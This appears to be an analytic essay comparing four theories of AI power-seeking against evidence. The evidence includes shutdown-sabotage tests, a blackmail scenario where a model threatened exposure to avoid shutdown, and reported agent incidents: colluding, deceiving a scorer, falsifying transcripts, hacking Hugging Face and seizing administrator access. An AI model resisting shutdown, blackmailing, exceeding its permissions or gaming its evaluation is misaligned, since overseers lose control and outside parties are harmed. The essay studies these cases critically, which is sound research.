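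Next, Ring and Orseau made the agents mortal by allowing the environment to rewrite their code. The reward-seeker can now have the highest reward at every step for as long as its code stays intact. In a simplified case, this makes it equivalent to an agent whose only aim is to survive. The prediction-seeker becomes much the same, except that it has to observe the world to notice threats, and those observations cause prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also tries to survive, since it needs its intelligence to go on learning, but survival without learning doesn't achieve its goal.

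The prediction-seeker and the knowledge-seeker both reduce uncertainty in some sense, but Ring and Orseau describe them as opposites in many ways, since the prediction-seeker avoids surprises while the knowledge-seeker looks for them. The prediction-seeker is closer to what Hallgren had in mind, but even that agent needs to control only its own inputs and whatever threatens them. This could still be dangerous, because Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent might make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

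Most of these results are informal arguments, as Ring and Orseau acknowledge, and several apply to agents that already know their environment. They conclude that the knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general AI because it behaves as its designers intended. This gives us reason to expect that it won't deceive itself, but not that it would be safe, because its utility function gives no weight to what its experiments do to people.

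An active-inference agent with strong preferences over its sensor readings might use a delusion box too. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining an agent's utility over its model of the environment instead. This approach requires the model to be accurate.

### When curiosity endangers the agent

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that, in every computable environment, eventually do as well as they can from wherever they have ended up. They assume that the agent can't get nearly maximal reward forever, and prove that any given event then either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is sure to end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has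 any real chance of destroying itself even if it tries.

The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying every action. If it gave up on one after *n* attempts, there would be a computable environment that had looked the same so far, but in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent can't give up. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *k* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 1 percent, that limit is about 37 percent after 100 attempts and 0.7 percent after 500.

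An operator who repeated a shutdown request forever would therefore eventually get such an agent to accept. The theorem applies to Inq, the agent from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. It doesn't apply to AIXI, which may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. A curious active-inference agent with strong preferences could stop exploring for the same reason.

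Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, whose drive to reduce uncertainty leads it to give up control at first. It explores by letting a mentor, perhaps a human, choose its actions, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

Experiments with video games show that curiosity can also keep an agent alive. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, where each agent's only reward was its error in predicting what would happen next. The researchers also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so that death was just another event. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because death took them back to the start, which they had seen many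 times and could easily predict. In *Breakout*, where the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, a long run of hits creates complicated new patterns, while losing the last life restores the original wall.

These agents avoided death because it offered them nothing new, but a preference for novelty can also attract an agent to danger. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave an agent a bonus for unfamiliar screens in *Montezuma's Revenge*, in addition to the score. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. The researchers suggest that these situations remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach.

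Death in a game is a poor model of shutdown, because the agent continues to learn in the next game. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on the bonus alone and stopped counting future bonuses at "game over", the agents explored less. The researchers had expected this, since a player who gets no curiosity bonus after death may become too cautious. Permanent shutdown is more like this setup. But an agent that expected to wake up to an unfamiliar job could find shutdown more interesting than staying on.

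Curiosity based on prediction error can make an agent prefer disorder. In the study of 54 environments, the researchers put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel at random. The agent could surprise itself indefinitely, and it learned to reach its goal far more slowly. Expected free energy has a similar flaw when it assigns a value of ln 3 to watching a random number generator.

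### Which claims the epistemic drive supports

The epistemic drive supports the usefulness claim. Staying on and gaining better sensors, more access and more computing time can all help an agent learn. In active inference, agents seek to reduce uncertainty in addition to whatever else they prefer, so agents with very different preferences can find the same resources useful.

Whether curiosity supports the pursuit claim depends on the choice the agent faces. Curiosity favours continuing if the agent expects to learn more by staying on and doesn't strongly prefer O. It favours accepting shutdown if that leads somewhere less familiar, and it has no effect if the agent already knows what it would find. It works against self-preservation when the most informative action is dangerous, or when the agent can learn by deferring to someone else.

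The case for the generality claim is much weaker, because a curious agent can have reason to leave other people's choices alone, and its curiosity about any one thing fades as it learns. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) reports that, in simulations comparing several kinds of agent, active inference favoured saving energy and making reliable observations, which led to a stable state instead of endless exploration. The simulated environments were simple, though, and an agent in a large world might never run out of things to learn. Hayashi and Takahashi warn that even an AI scientist seeking truth out of pure curiosity might seek power. It might, if its research needed enough equipment and it cared about nothing else, but it would then be using power as a means to a single goal, like Omohundro's chess player.

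## What does the behaviour of current AI systems show?

The four models disagree about what should make an AI system more or less likely to keep power. Researchers have run tests on language models that bear on this disagreement, and the behaviour of a large group of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provided further, unplanned evidence.

An expected-utility agent should seek more power as it becomes more competent and plans further ahead. Rewording a shutdown request should hardly affect its behaviour unless the new wording changes its goal or its options. A shard agent's response should depend on how closely the situation resembles its training. In simulator theory, the response depends on what the text implies about the character and the story, and a small cue could reverse it. An active-inference agent should explore most where it is most uncertain, and explore less once it has learned what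 it can.

A language model's instructions complicate these comparisons. A new sentence in the prompt can give the model a different goal, resemble a different part of its training, suggest a different character or remove an uncertainty. To rule out the expected-utility model, we therefore have to find out what the new wording changed as well as whether it affected behaviour.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

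In 2025, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research put language models in a situation much like the shutdown choice. Each model worked through a series of maths problems, running a command to get each one. Partway through, it received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on with the problems.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews a later version of this test, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tried thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the user's prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the prompt told it to accept shutdown even if this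 interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 percent when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

More capable models resisted shutdown more, as the expected-utility model predicts. But Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so a weaker model that tried and failed to stay on would have appeared to accept shutdown. Thorstad is not surprised by the high rates of resistance, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

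Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines whether unclear instructions explain the resistance. The company's interpretability team built its own version of the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five situations. It used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the problem that would shut it down.

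| Situation | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning arrives before the task is finished | 7% |
| Same, but the prompt says in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Same, but the prompt says that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| Same, and the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown request arrives after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations, over 500 runs each. (A model that never resists in 1,000 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent.)

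The last two situations are the most informative about power-seeking. An agent that wanted to survive, or that had plans beyond the maths test, should object more to being replaced than to being interrupted. And if training had given these models the power-seeking habit that Turner predicts, they would have had some tendency to stay on after their work was done. None did so in 2,000 runs. The models seem to have continued in the other situations because they had not finished the maths. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after an advance instruction, its written reasoning mentioned completing the task or saving its progress, which supports this explanation.

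The successful prompt changed two things at once. It gave shutdown priority, and it also instructed the model to keep running the command, which Gemini had sometimes failed to do because it treated stopping as the way to comply. The experiment also left out Grok 4, the model that had resisted shutdown the most. The earlier prompt was not very ambiguous either, since a person who had agreed to hand over their pen on request during a maths quiz would not normally hide it.

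Another explanation, suggested by simulator theory, is that the model took the warning as part of a puzzle. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply with the original version, it considered in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. In the smaller number of runs where it disobeyed an advance instruction, the share was 89 percent. This also weakens the result about replacement, because a model that suspects a test may not believe that anyone is about to wipe it.

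Some of Gemini's other actions look like exploration. It listed the files on the machine or tried to read the shutdown script, and it stopped once the instructions were clear. Both an active-inference agent and an expected-utility agent that expected the files to help it decide would behave like this, so the test can't distinguish between those two models.

In the discussion of Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that the results are what instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, the models inferred that shutdown would prevent them from completing a task and acted to stop it, and the clearer prompt worked only because they currently give more weight to following instructions. Another participant distinguished this narrow tendency, which depends on the task, from a general tendency to stay on whenever possible. The narrow tendency is enough to explain the results, so the results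 add no evidence for the general one. The first reader replied that a system only has to reason further to conclude that staying on helps with many tasks.

A planner with lasting goals would conclude that, but these models may not have had lasting goals. They accepted shutdown after submitting their answers, when they no longer had a task that survival would help them finish. For the shutdown choice, the tests support the pursuit claim while a task is under way and count against the generality claim for three models from 2025.

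BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week replication and concludes that apparent alignment failures can have mundane causes. The replication used Palisade's less strict measure and tried no other way of shutting the model down. The main question it left open was whether resistance would return, even with clear instructions, if the stakes were higher or the shutdown looked like a system fault. Developers have since moved on to other models. By July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that it had trained to be unusually persistent, and we can infer little about either from o3's compliance.

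### Blackmail and its plot

In Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could read fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic reported that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to do harm of this kind, including blackmail and corporate espionage, when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals (passage reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

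An expected-utility agent might blackmail the supervisor because it has a goal, a deadline and only one effective way to prevent the shutdown. Simulator theory predicts the same behaviour, because a thriller reader who found an affair and a deadline in the same emails would expect blackmail. Shard theory makes no definite prediction, because nobody knows which training episodes the scenario most resembles. Active inference adds little, since the model already had the information it needed from the emails.

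A test could separate the first two explanations by keeping the stakes the same and making the story less dramatic. If the model could stop the shutdown just as reliably by citing an obscure clause in a contract, a planner should do that about as often as it resorts to blackmail, while a model that was following the plot should do it less often.

### Lessons from research on talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and impressed people by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated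 requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar mistakes in research on whether AI systems scheme. They make four criticisms:

- *Anecdote.* In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker and lied to them to get past a test for bots. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested the hiring site and did the browsing.
- *Missing controls.* One study reported that models often cheat at chess, but its definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might simply have been bad ones.
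- *Weak theory.* Researchers rarely say in advance what would count as scheming and what would count as following confusing instructions.
- *Loaded language.* Papers describe models as "willing" or "pretending" when simpler descriptions would fit. An actor who plays a gangster has not revealed any wish to hurt people.

The blackmail study is open to several of these criticisms. According to its supplementary materials, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The study therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but not how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

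The criticism of the shutdown tests is less convincing. Summerfield and colleagues compare them to telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better, a case where nobody is alarmed if the model wavers. But a model can recommend either dessert directly, whereas the models in the shutdown test had to think of a way to disable the script. The power-seeking prediction is about that kind of extra step, taken as a means to an end. The critics are right, though, that a frightening story can make ordinary confusion look sinister, and DeepMind's comparison of prompts is the kind of controlled experiment they ask for.

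They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

### From staged tests to real incidents

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, rather than agents in fictional offices. It judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make one that would be hard to stop. METR let the companies redact information and withdraw silently at any point before they approved the report, so the public evidence may be incomplete.

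In 25 of the cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an agent knowingly exceeded its task and took steps to hide something. In five of these, the steps could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent managed to disable its monitors or erase the evidence. These cases show that such behaviour happens, but we can't work out a rate without knowing how many times agents stayed within their limits.

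The largest incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw and submit a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

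Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They soon found another way to produce the required data, but after reading a paper about the benchmark, they concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by the wrong method. They spent days trying to deceive this scorer, although OpenAI was not running one and they could have passed by submitting the data.

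### Power, task completion or curiosity?

To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. These transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
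| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 percent of the agents were mainly motivated by understanding or reaching the scorer, and roughly 30 percent by finding solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. It did much of its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. METR acknowledges that it would have had difficulty noticing if the model had misled it.

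Two thirds of these agents sought infrastructure or credentials, which are forms of power, but mostly as a means of passing the test. Agents with different tasks sought the same resources, as the usefulness claim predicts. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it appears, because the agents were copies of a few related models, were all trying to satisfy the same scorer, and could read each other's plans.

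The agents' interest in the scorer might look like the curiosity of an active-inference agent. Agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something interesting. One of the main coordinators considered retrieving other agents' logs because, even if everything else failed, they could contain "novel exploration".

Other agents sought information only when they judged the likely benefit to be worth the risk. One had prepared a risky experiment on the scoring process. Shortly before handing in its work, it estimated that its existing answer was more than 90 percent likely to be accepted, that the experiment would help in less than 5 percent of cases, and that running it might carry a risk of over 20 percent of failing the task. It abandoned the experiment. An expected-utility agent makes this kind of calculation, but this agent's written reasoning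 may not reliably show what caused its choice.

Self-preservation explains very little of what happened. Agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs so that others could learn from the results. One agent that still had a large budget decided that its own chances were already close to zero and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." An agent whose only goal was to pass its own test would have had no reason to help the others at its own expense. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes similar earlier findings, in which models protected other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive.

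Simulator theory offers one explanation for this loyalty. Agents that found the message board read hundreds of messages about a "collective" with roles, commitments and sacrifices, and continued in the same style. But OpenAI also trains its models to work together, so a shard theorist could say that a habit of cooperation carried over to a new setting, and the incident doesn't let us choose between the two explanations.

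The agents also applied ethical limits unevenly. Most of those whose reasoning METR examined recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one agent refused to join in. Others carried on because their task was impossible and their peers were doing it. Yet one agent, while using someone else's compromised system, proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask politely for access, and obeyed when another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering. This is difficult to explain as the policy of an agent with one consistent set of values, since a polite email seems less harmful than the break-in. It fits shard theory better, because training might have produced a strong aversion to manipulating people and a weaker one to entering computer systems, especially in an exercise about entering computer systems.

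Agents rarely seemed to be trying to escape human control. They falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, usually in small tests, but the reasoning METR saw was about fooling the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by people, but it also found no agent that tried to alert a person to what was happening. By July 13, agents had obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, and METR could not tell whether they had used it.

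### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* emphasises the search for solutions more than METR does. It describes the attack as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a good score. It attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents into the attack.

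Impossible tasks seem to have been crucial. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If the agents had a general desire for power, it should have appeared among those with solvable tasks too. An expected-utility agent that wanted only to pass would cheat mainly when it could not pass honestly, which is much closer to what happened.

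OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason. This matches the expectation that agents seek more power when they plan further ahead. But agents that work for longer also have more chances to get stuck and to find the board, so longer runs could have had this effect even if the agents never planned far ahead.

The training records provide the best evidence for Turner's account of power as a habit. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident.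 This comparison is useful because it follows one model as it learns, while InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, compares finished models that were trained with different kinds of reinforcement learning and may differ in many other ways.

The records also fit an expected-utility agent that was getting better at finding ways to succeed. To distinguish a habit from a plan, researchers could give the trained model an easy task in an environment where it could gain extra access. A planner that cared only about the task would ignore the access, while an agent with a habit of acquiring power would sometimes take it. The behaviour was concentrated on unsolved tasks, which suggests that any such habit was weak or depended on the agent being stuck.

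After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and system prompt from OpenAI's coding product. An effect this large is easy to explain with shards or personas, because the prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and may make the situation more like those in which training rewarded restraint. It is harder to explain if the model is an agent with a fixed goal of getting a high score. But an agent whose goal is to follow its instructions would also change its behaviour, and OpenAI changed the software as well as the prompt, so the prompt may not explain the whole drop.

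OpenAI's account of how training produced the behaviour still needs independent confirmation. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and saw about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI set the scope of their work, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training. One reader of the forum edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

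## Where do the four accounts agree, and how much is the agreement worth?

Most of what current AI systems have done fits more than one of the four models, so we can't yet tell from the tests which model to use. That would matter less if all four led to the same prediction. The first two claims in the table are about the shutdown choice, for an agent that looks far enough ahead to compare lasting outcomes. "Only if" introduces a condition that the model leaves open.

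| Model | Usefulness claim | Pursuit claim | Generality claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes | Only if the agent ranks A, B or C above O | Only if near-total control is within reach and the agent's other goals don't count against taking it |
| Shard theory | Only if a shard ranks outcomes, and only where that shard is active | Only if the bids for continuing outweigh the bids for shutdown | Only if a power-seeking shard is active in most contexts, or the shards merge into a broad goal that power serves |
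| Simulator theory | No for the network; for a persona, only if it has goals of its own | Only if the text makes a resisting persona likely | Only if such a persona recurs and its actions add up |
| Active inference | Yes | Only if the agent's preference for O is weak, or curiosity outweighs it | Only if many things could disturb what the agent prefers, and control would prevent them |

Only two cells in the table contain an unqualified yes. All four models allow for an agent that seeks power everywhere, but none implies that every agent keeps power when it can.

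### The structure behind the conditions

Many of the conditions describe the same kind of agent, one that chooses among plans by their predicted outcomes, looks far ahead, and has goals beyond its immediate task. An agent that lacks any one of these features also lacks the usual reason to stay on. If it doesn't plan, it can't stay on as a means to something else. If it looks only one step ahead, it never considers A, B or C. If it wants only to finish a backup, it loses nothing by shutting down once the backup is done.

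The shared result, in the form Weisberg recommends, would be a conditional claim that, other things being equal, an agent with all three features will tend to keep power unless its goals favour giving it up. Joe Carlsmith builds part of this structure into his argument for existential risk. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reports that he limits the argument to systems that plan as agents and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, political strategy and persuasion.

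The expected-utility model and active inference both assume planning, since an agent in either model compares its options by what it expects to follow from them. Neither model fixes how far ahead the agent looks or whether its goals extend beyond the task. The counting arguments, however, implicitly assume broad goals, because they count over random ones. If we draw each outcome's reward at random between 0 and 1, the chance that two outcomes get exactly the same reward is zero, so practically every agent in the count cares which of O, A, B and C happens. An agent that cared only about a finished job would value all four equally, and permuting four equal rewards would give it no reason to stay on.

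Shard theory comes closer to deriving the structure, because it describes how reflexes could grow into planning and narrow values into broad ones, though Turner acknowledges gaps in the account. In simulator theory, pre-training gives the network none of the three features as goals of its own. A persona can have all of them if such a character fits the text and the network can portray it competently, and reinforcement learning on long tasks may add them regardless of the text.

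So the whole structure doesn't follow from any of the models. An agent can also keep power without that structure. A persona might resist shutdown because similar characters in stories do, and a shard that formed around acquiring computing time might go on acquiring it for no further purpose. The conditional doesn't cover these cases, because it applies only to power-seeking that comes from planning.

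### Does agreement count as evidence?

Models from economics, human learning, language modelling and neuroscience all allow for general power-seeking, but their agreement may not be significant. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected to drawing conclusions from agreement between models in biology. As Weisberg explains their objection, a result that follows from every model in a set must be true if we know that at least one of the models is true. But if we know that all the models are false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence for or against the result. Orzack and Sober also complained that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*).

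The objection applies fully to the four models, because nobody knows that any of them is true of a particular system, and each is probably false in some respects.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that scientific models are rarely just true or false. A useful model has a part that may well be true and other parts that its builder added for convenience. Let *C* be the core the models share, *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on the parts that vary, and *R* the result. If *C* and *V*₁ together imply *R*, and *C* and *V*₂ do too, then *R* follows whenever *C* and either *V* hold. If the *V*s cover every admissible possibility, *C* implies *R* by itself. If they cover only a wide range, we may still conclude that *C* usually implies *R*. Levins admitted that this would not be a very exciting theorem, but thought it could be good biology.

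He also denied trying to reach the truth without observation. Biologists use observation to choose the core and the plausible variations, and again to test what follows from the core.

In our case, *C* is a planning agent with a long horizon and broad goals, *R* is the tendency to keep power, and the *V*s are the ways of representing the agent's goals, such as utilities, shard bids and preferred observations. The *V*s don't cover every possibility. For example, an agent could plan years ahead, care about the whole world and still follow a fixed rule never to resist its operator. We can therefore conclude at most that *C* usually leads to *R*. To find out whether developers are building systems that fit *C*, we have to observe those systems.

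Weisberg traced our confidence in a robust result to what he calls low-level confirmation, which is evidence that a kind of mathematics can represent a kind of system. If a population is growing logistically, ecologists can be almost sure that the logistic equation will describe its growth, because equations of this type have worked before. Researchers have much less of this evidence for trained networks. Turner and colleagues had to assume that a trained agent's goals resemble a reward function, shard theory has no way to measure a bid, and active inference doesn't specify what an AI system prefers.

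Weisberg also suggested that if a sufficiently varied set of models of a phenomenon shares a structure, the phenomenon itself very likely has that structure too. This is plausible when scientists have built each model by studying the phenomenon. But the expected-utility model includes planning because economists wanted to describe a rational chooser, so its inclusion is little evidence of what happens inside a trained network.

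Other philosophers disagree about whether robustness is ever evidence. *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* (Plutynski 2004) defends robustness as a tool for, "if not confirmation, then something near enough". On the other side, *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021) examines the intuition that it would be too great a coincidence for several models to agree on something false.

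Harris imagines a person stepping on several scales from different manufacturers, all of which show 300 pounds. It is hard to believe that unrelated faults produced the same wrong number, so the person probably weighs 300 pounds. That weight explains the agreement because it causes each reading. A fact about the world has no similar connection to the result of a mathematical model, so even if the result is true, we still have to explain why several models with false assumptions all led to it.

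Kuorikoski and colleagues, whose argument Harris criticises, distinguish two kinds of false assumption. A *Galilean* assumption leaves out one real influence so that we can study another by itself. For example, we assumed in the shutdown choice that continuing had no drawback of its own. If we add a penalty for staying on and the agent then accepts shutdown, we learn that penalties matter. A *tractability* assumption only makes the mathematics manageable, so a result that depends on it may be an artefact. Giving every permutation of a goal the same weight is close to a tractability assumption. The agent accepts shutdown for a quarter of the permutations in both the expected-utility and active-inference models, but the figures match because we used the same counting rule.

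### How separate are the four models?

When scales from different manufacturers agree, the reading is convincing because the scales probably don't share a fault. The four models also have different origins, but most of them contain the same part once we add planning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

An active-inference agent with nothing to learn, a shard that ranks outcomes and a persona that plans for a lasting goal all choose much as an expected-utility maximizer would. So when these models yield an agent that keeps power as a means to its goals, they do so through the same calculation, and the agreement among the four accounts counts as only one argument.

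The models are more independent where they give different answers, for instance when the agent can't predict what will happen if it continues, or when the shutdown request comes in an unfamiliar form. These cases are more useful for testing the models than cases where they agree.

Habit and imitation are also independent of the calculation. They would add support for the pursuit claim if we had evidence that they operate in real systems. But they would not confirm the conditional about planning agents, because they produce power-seeking in another way.

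### Would an AI system see the same options?

In all our solutions to the shutdown choice, we also assume that the agent divides the world up much as we do. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) questions this assumption. Arguments from instrumental convergence often assume that artificial general intelligences will have world models (internal representations of how the world works) like ours. Without that assumption, according to the paper, it is unclear whether such systems would seek the kinds of power that people usually worry about, or any familiar kind at all.

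For example, suppose the file agent's world model represents only how many copies of the files exist. The agent then can't distinguish O, in which the files are unchanged, from A, in which they have moved to a new server. If we randomly rank the three results it can distinguish, the one shared by O and A comes first a third of the time, and the agent is then indifferent between accepting shutdown and continuing. The rest of the time it continues. It never strictly prefers shutdown, so the usefulness claim still holds, although the numbers differ.

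A world model that left out the agent itself would have a larger effect. The agent might not realise that accepting shutdown would prevent it from moving or backing up the files later. It would then have no reason to resist, however much it wanted those results.

The objection is strong against predictions that AI systems will specifically seek money, computing hardware or political influence. It is weaker against the theorems, which concern what an agent can reach, not any familiar kind of power. It is probably also weaker for language models than for systems that learn without human data, because predicting human writing requires a network to represent many of the distinctions people make.

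The objection also doesn't show that AI systems are safe. The paper warns that an AI with an unfamiliar world model might find kinds of power that nobody has thought to guard against, and it recommends working to align AI systems' world models as well as their values.

### Attempts to join the models

If the four models overlap this much, it may be better to combine them than to count how many agree. Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023) argue in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* that a simulator is nearly the same as the generative model inside an active-inference agent. Both predict what comes next and learn by reducing their prediction errors.

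The main differences are that an active-inference agent acts on the world as well as predicting it, and usually learns continuously instead of in separate training runs. Descriptions of humans as active-inference systems also include "fixed priors", beliefs that don't change with the evidence and so work like desires.

Kulveit and rosehadshar point out that a language model already acts on the world it learns from. People post its text on websites, follow its plans and pick up its phrases. In 2023 models had little chance to perceive these effects, because developers trained them only occasionally and on old data. Kulveit writes in *Bridging Predictive Minds* that language models fit the active-inference theory except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results. Developers could close the loop by updating a model continuously, by fine-tuning it or by connecting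 it to the internet, and they have good practical reasons to do so. Agents that run commands and read the output now have part of this loop.

The essay's predictions about what follows are more speculative. A model that perceives the effects of its own actions should learn more about itself, which would remove one obstacle to seeing shutdown as a loss. Its predictions should also start to change the world to match them. For example, if a model finds a good way to explain a formula, people learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next training run strengthens whatever produced it.

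Kulveit and rosehadshar emphasise that the pull toward predictability doesn't require the model to want anything. It also doesn't necessarily favour power. In the earlier example, robots in the training scenes refuse to shut down one time in ten. Even the best predictor has an average loss of about 0.33 on these scenes, using natural logarithms, because it can't predict which robots will refuse. If its output could influence future scenes, the loss would fall to 0 if robots either always refused or always accepted. Because they start out refusing only one time in ten, a gradual pull toward predictability would lead to acceptance.

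In the discussion of *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, janus, who wrote the original simulators essay, accepted the translation and reported having merged the two theories since writing that essay. But goals that reach beyond the task still don't follow from the combined theory. They would have to come from the fixed priors or from whatever post-training adds in their place.

Richard Ngo is trying to develop a theory of agency that draws on both expected utility and active inference. He thinks active inference lacks a way to model strategic interactions between different goals. Economists can already study these interactions when the goals belong to separate utility maximizers. The same problem arises for shards. In our earlier example, the task shard bid 2 for continuing and the compliance shard bid 3 for shutdown, so the agent continued with a probability of 0.27. If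 the compliance shard learned to bid 5, that probability would fall to 0.05. If the task shard then learned to bid 5 too, the probability would rise to 0.5. Shard theory has no rule for where this bidding ends. A theory that supplied one could help settle whether a single power-seeking goal inside an agent would take over or whether the other goals would hold it back.

Combining the models would leave fewer independent ones to agree, but it could explain why they agree. Harris considers whether several models might give the same result because they are special cases of a more general one, as another philosopher, Räz, has tried to show for models of predators and prey. Such a model for AI agents would let us check whether the planning structure is the same in each theory, which we now have to judge by inspection.

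### The worry without a single-minded maximizer

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI could be very dangerous even if the standard argument for power-seeking fails. In the version he describes, a model learns from many training tasks that power is useful and applies that lesson to the real world, at the expense of humans. Amodei considers this a vague argument about incentives that people have mistaken for a proof. He says it assumes that a model pursues a single narrow goal by working out the best means to it, whereas real models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text. Developers can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out the method from the goal.

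The point about a single goal is weaker than it sounds, because a utility function can combine any number of values. The three-to-one count for the shutdown choice doesn't require any of them to be narrow, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't require the agent to maximize. Amodei's remark about teaching the means is more important because, if it is right, AI systems may not choose their methods by planning at all.

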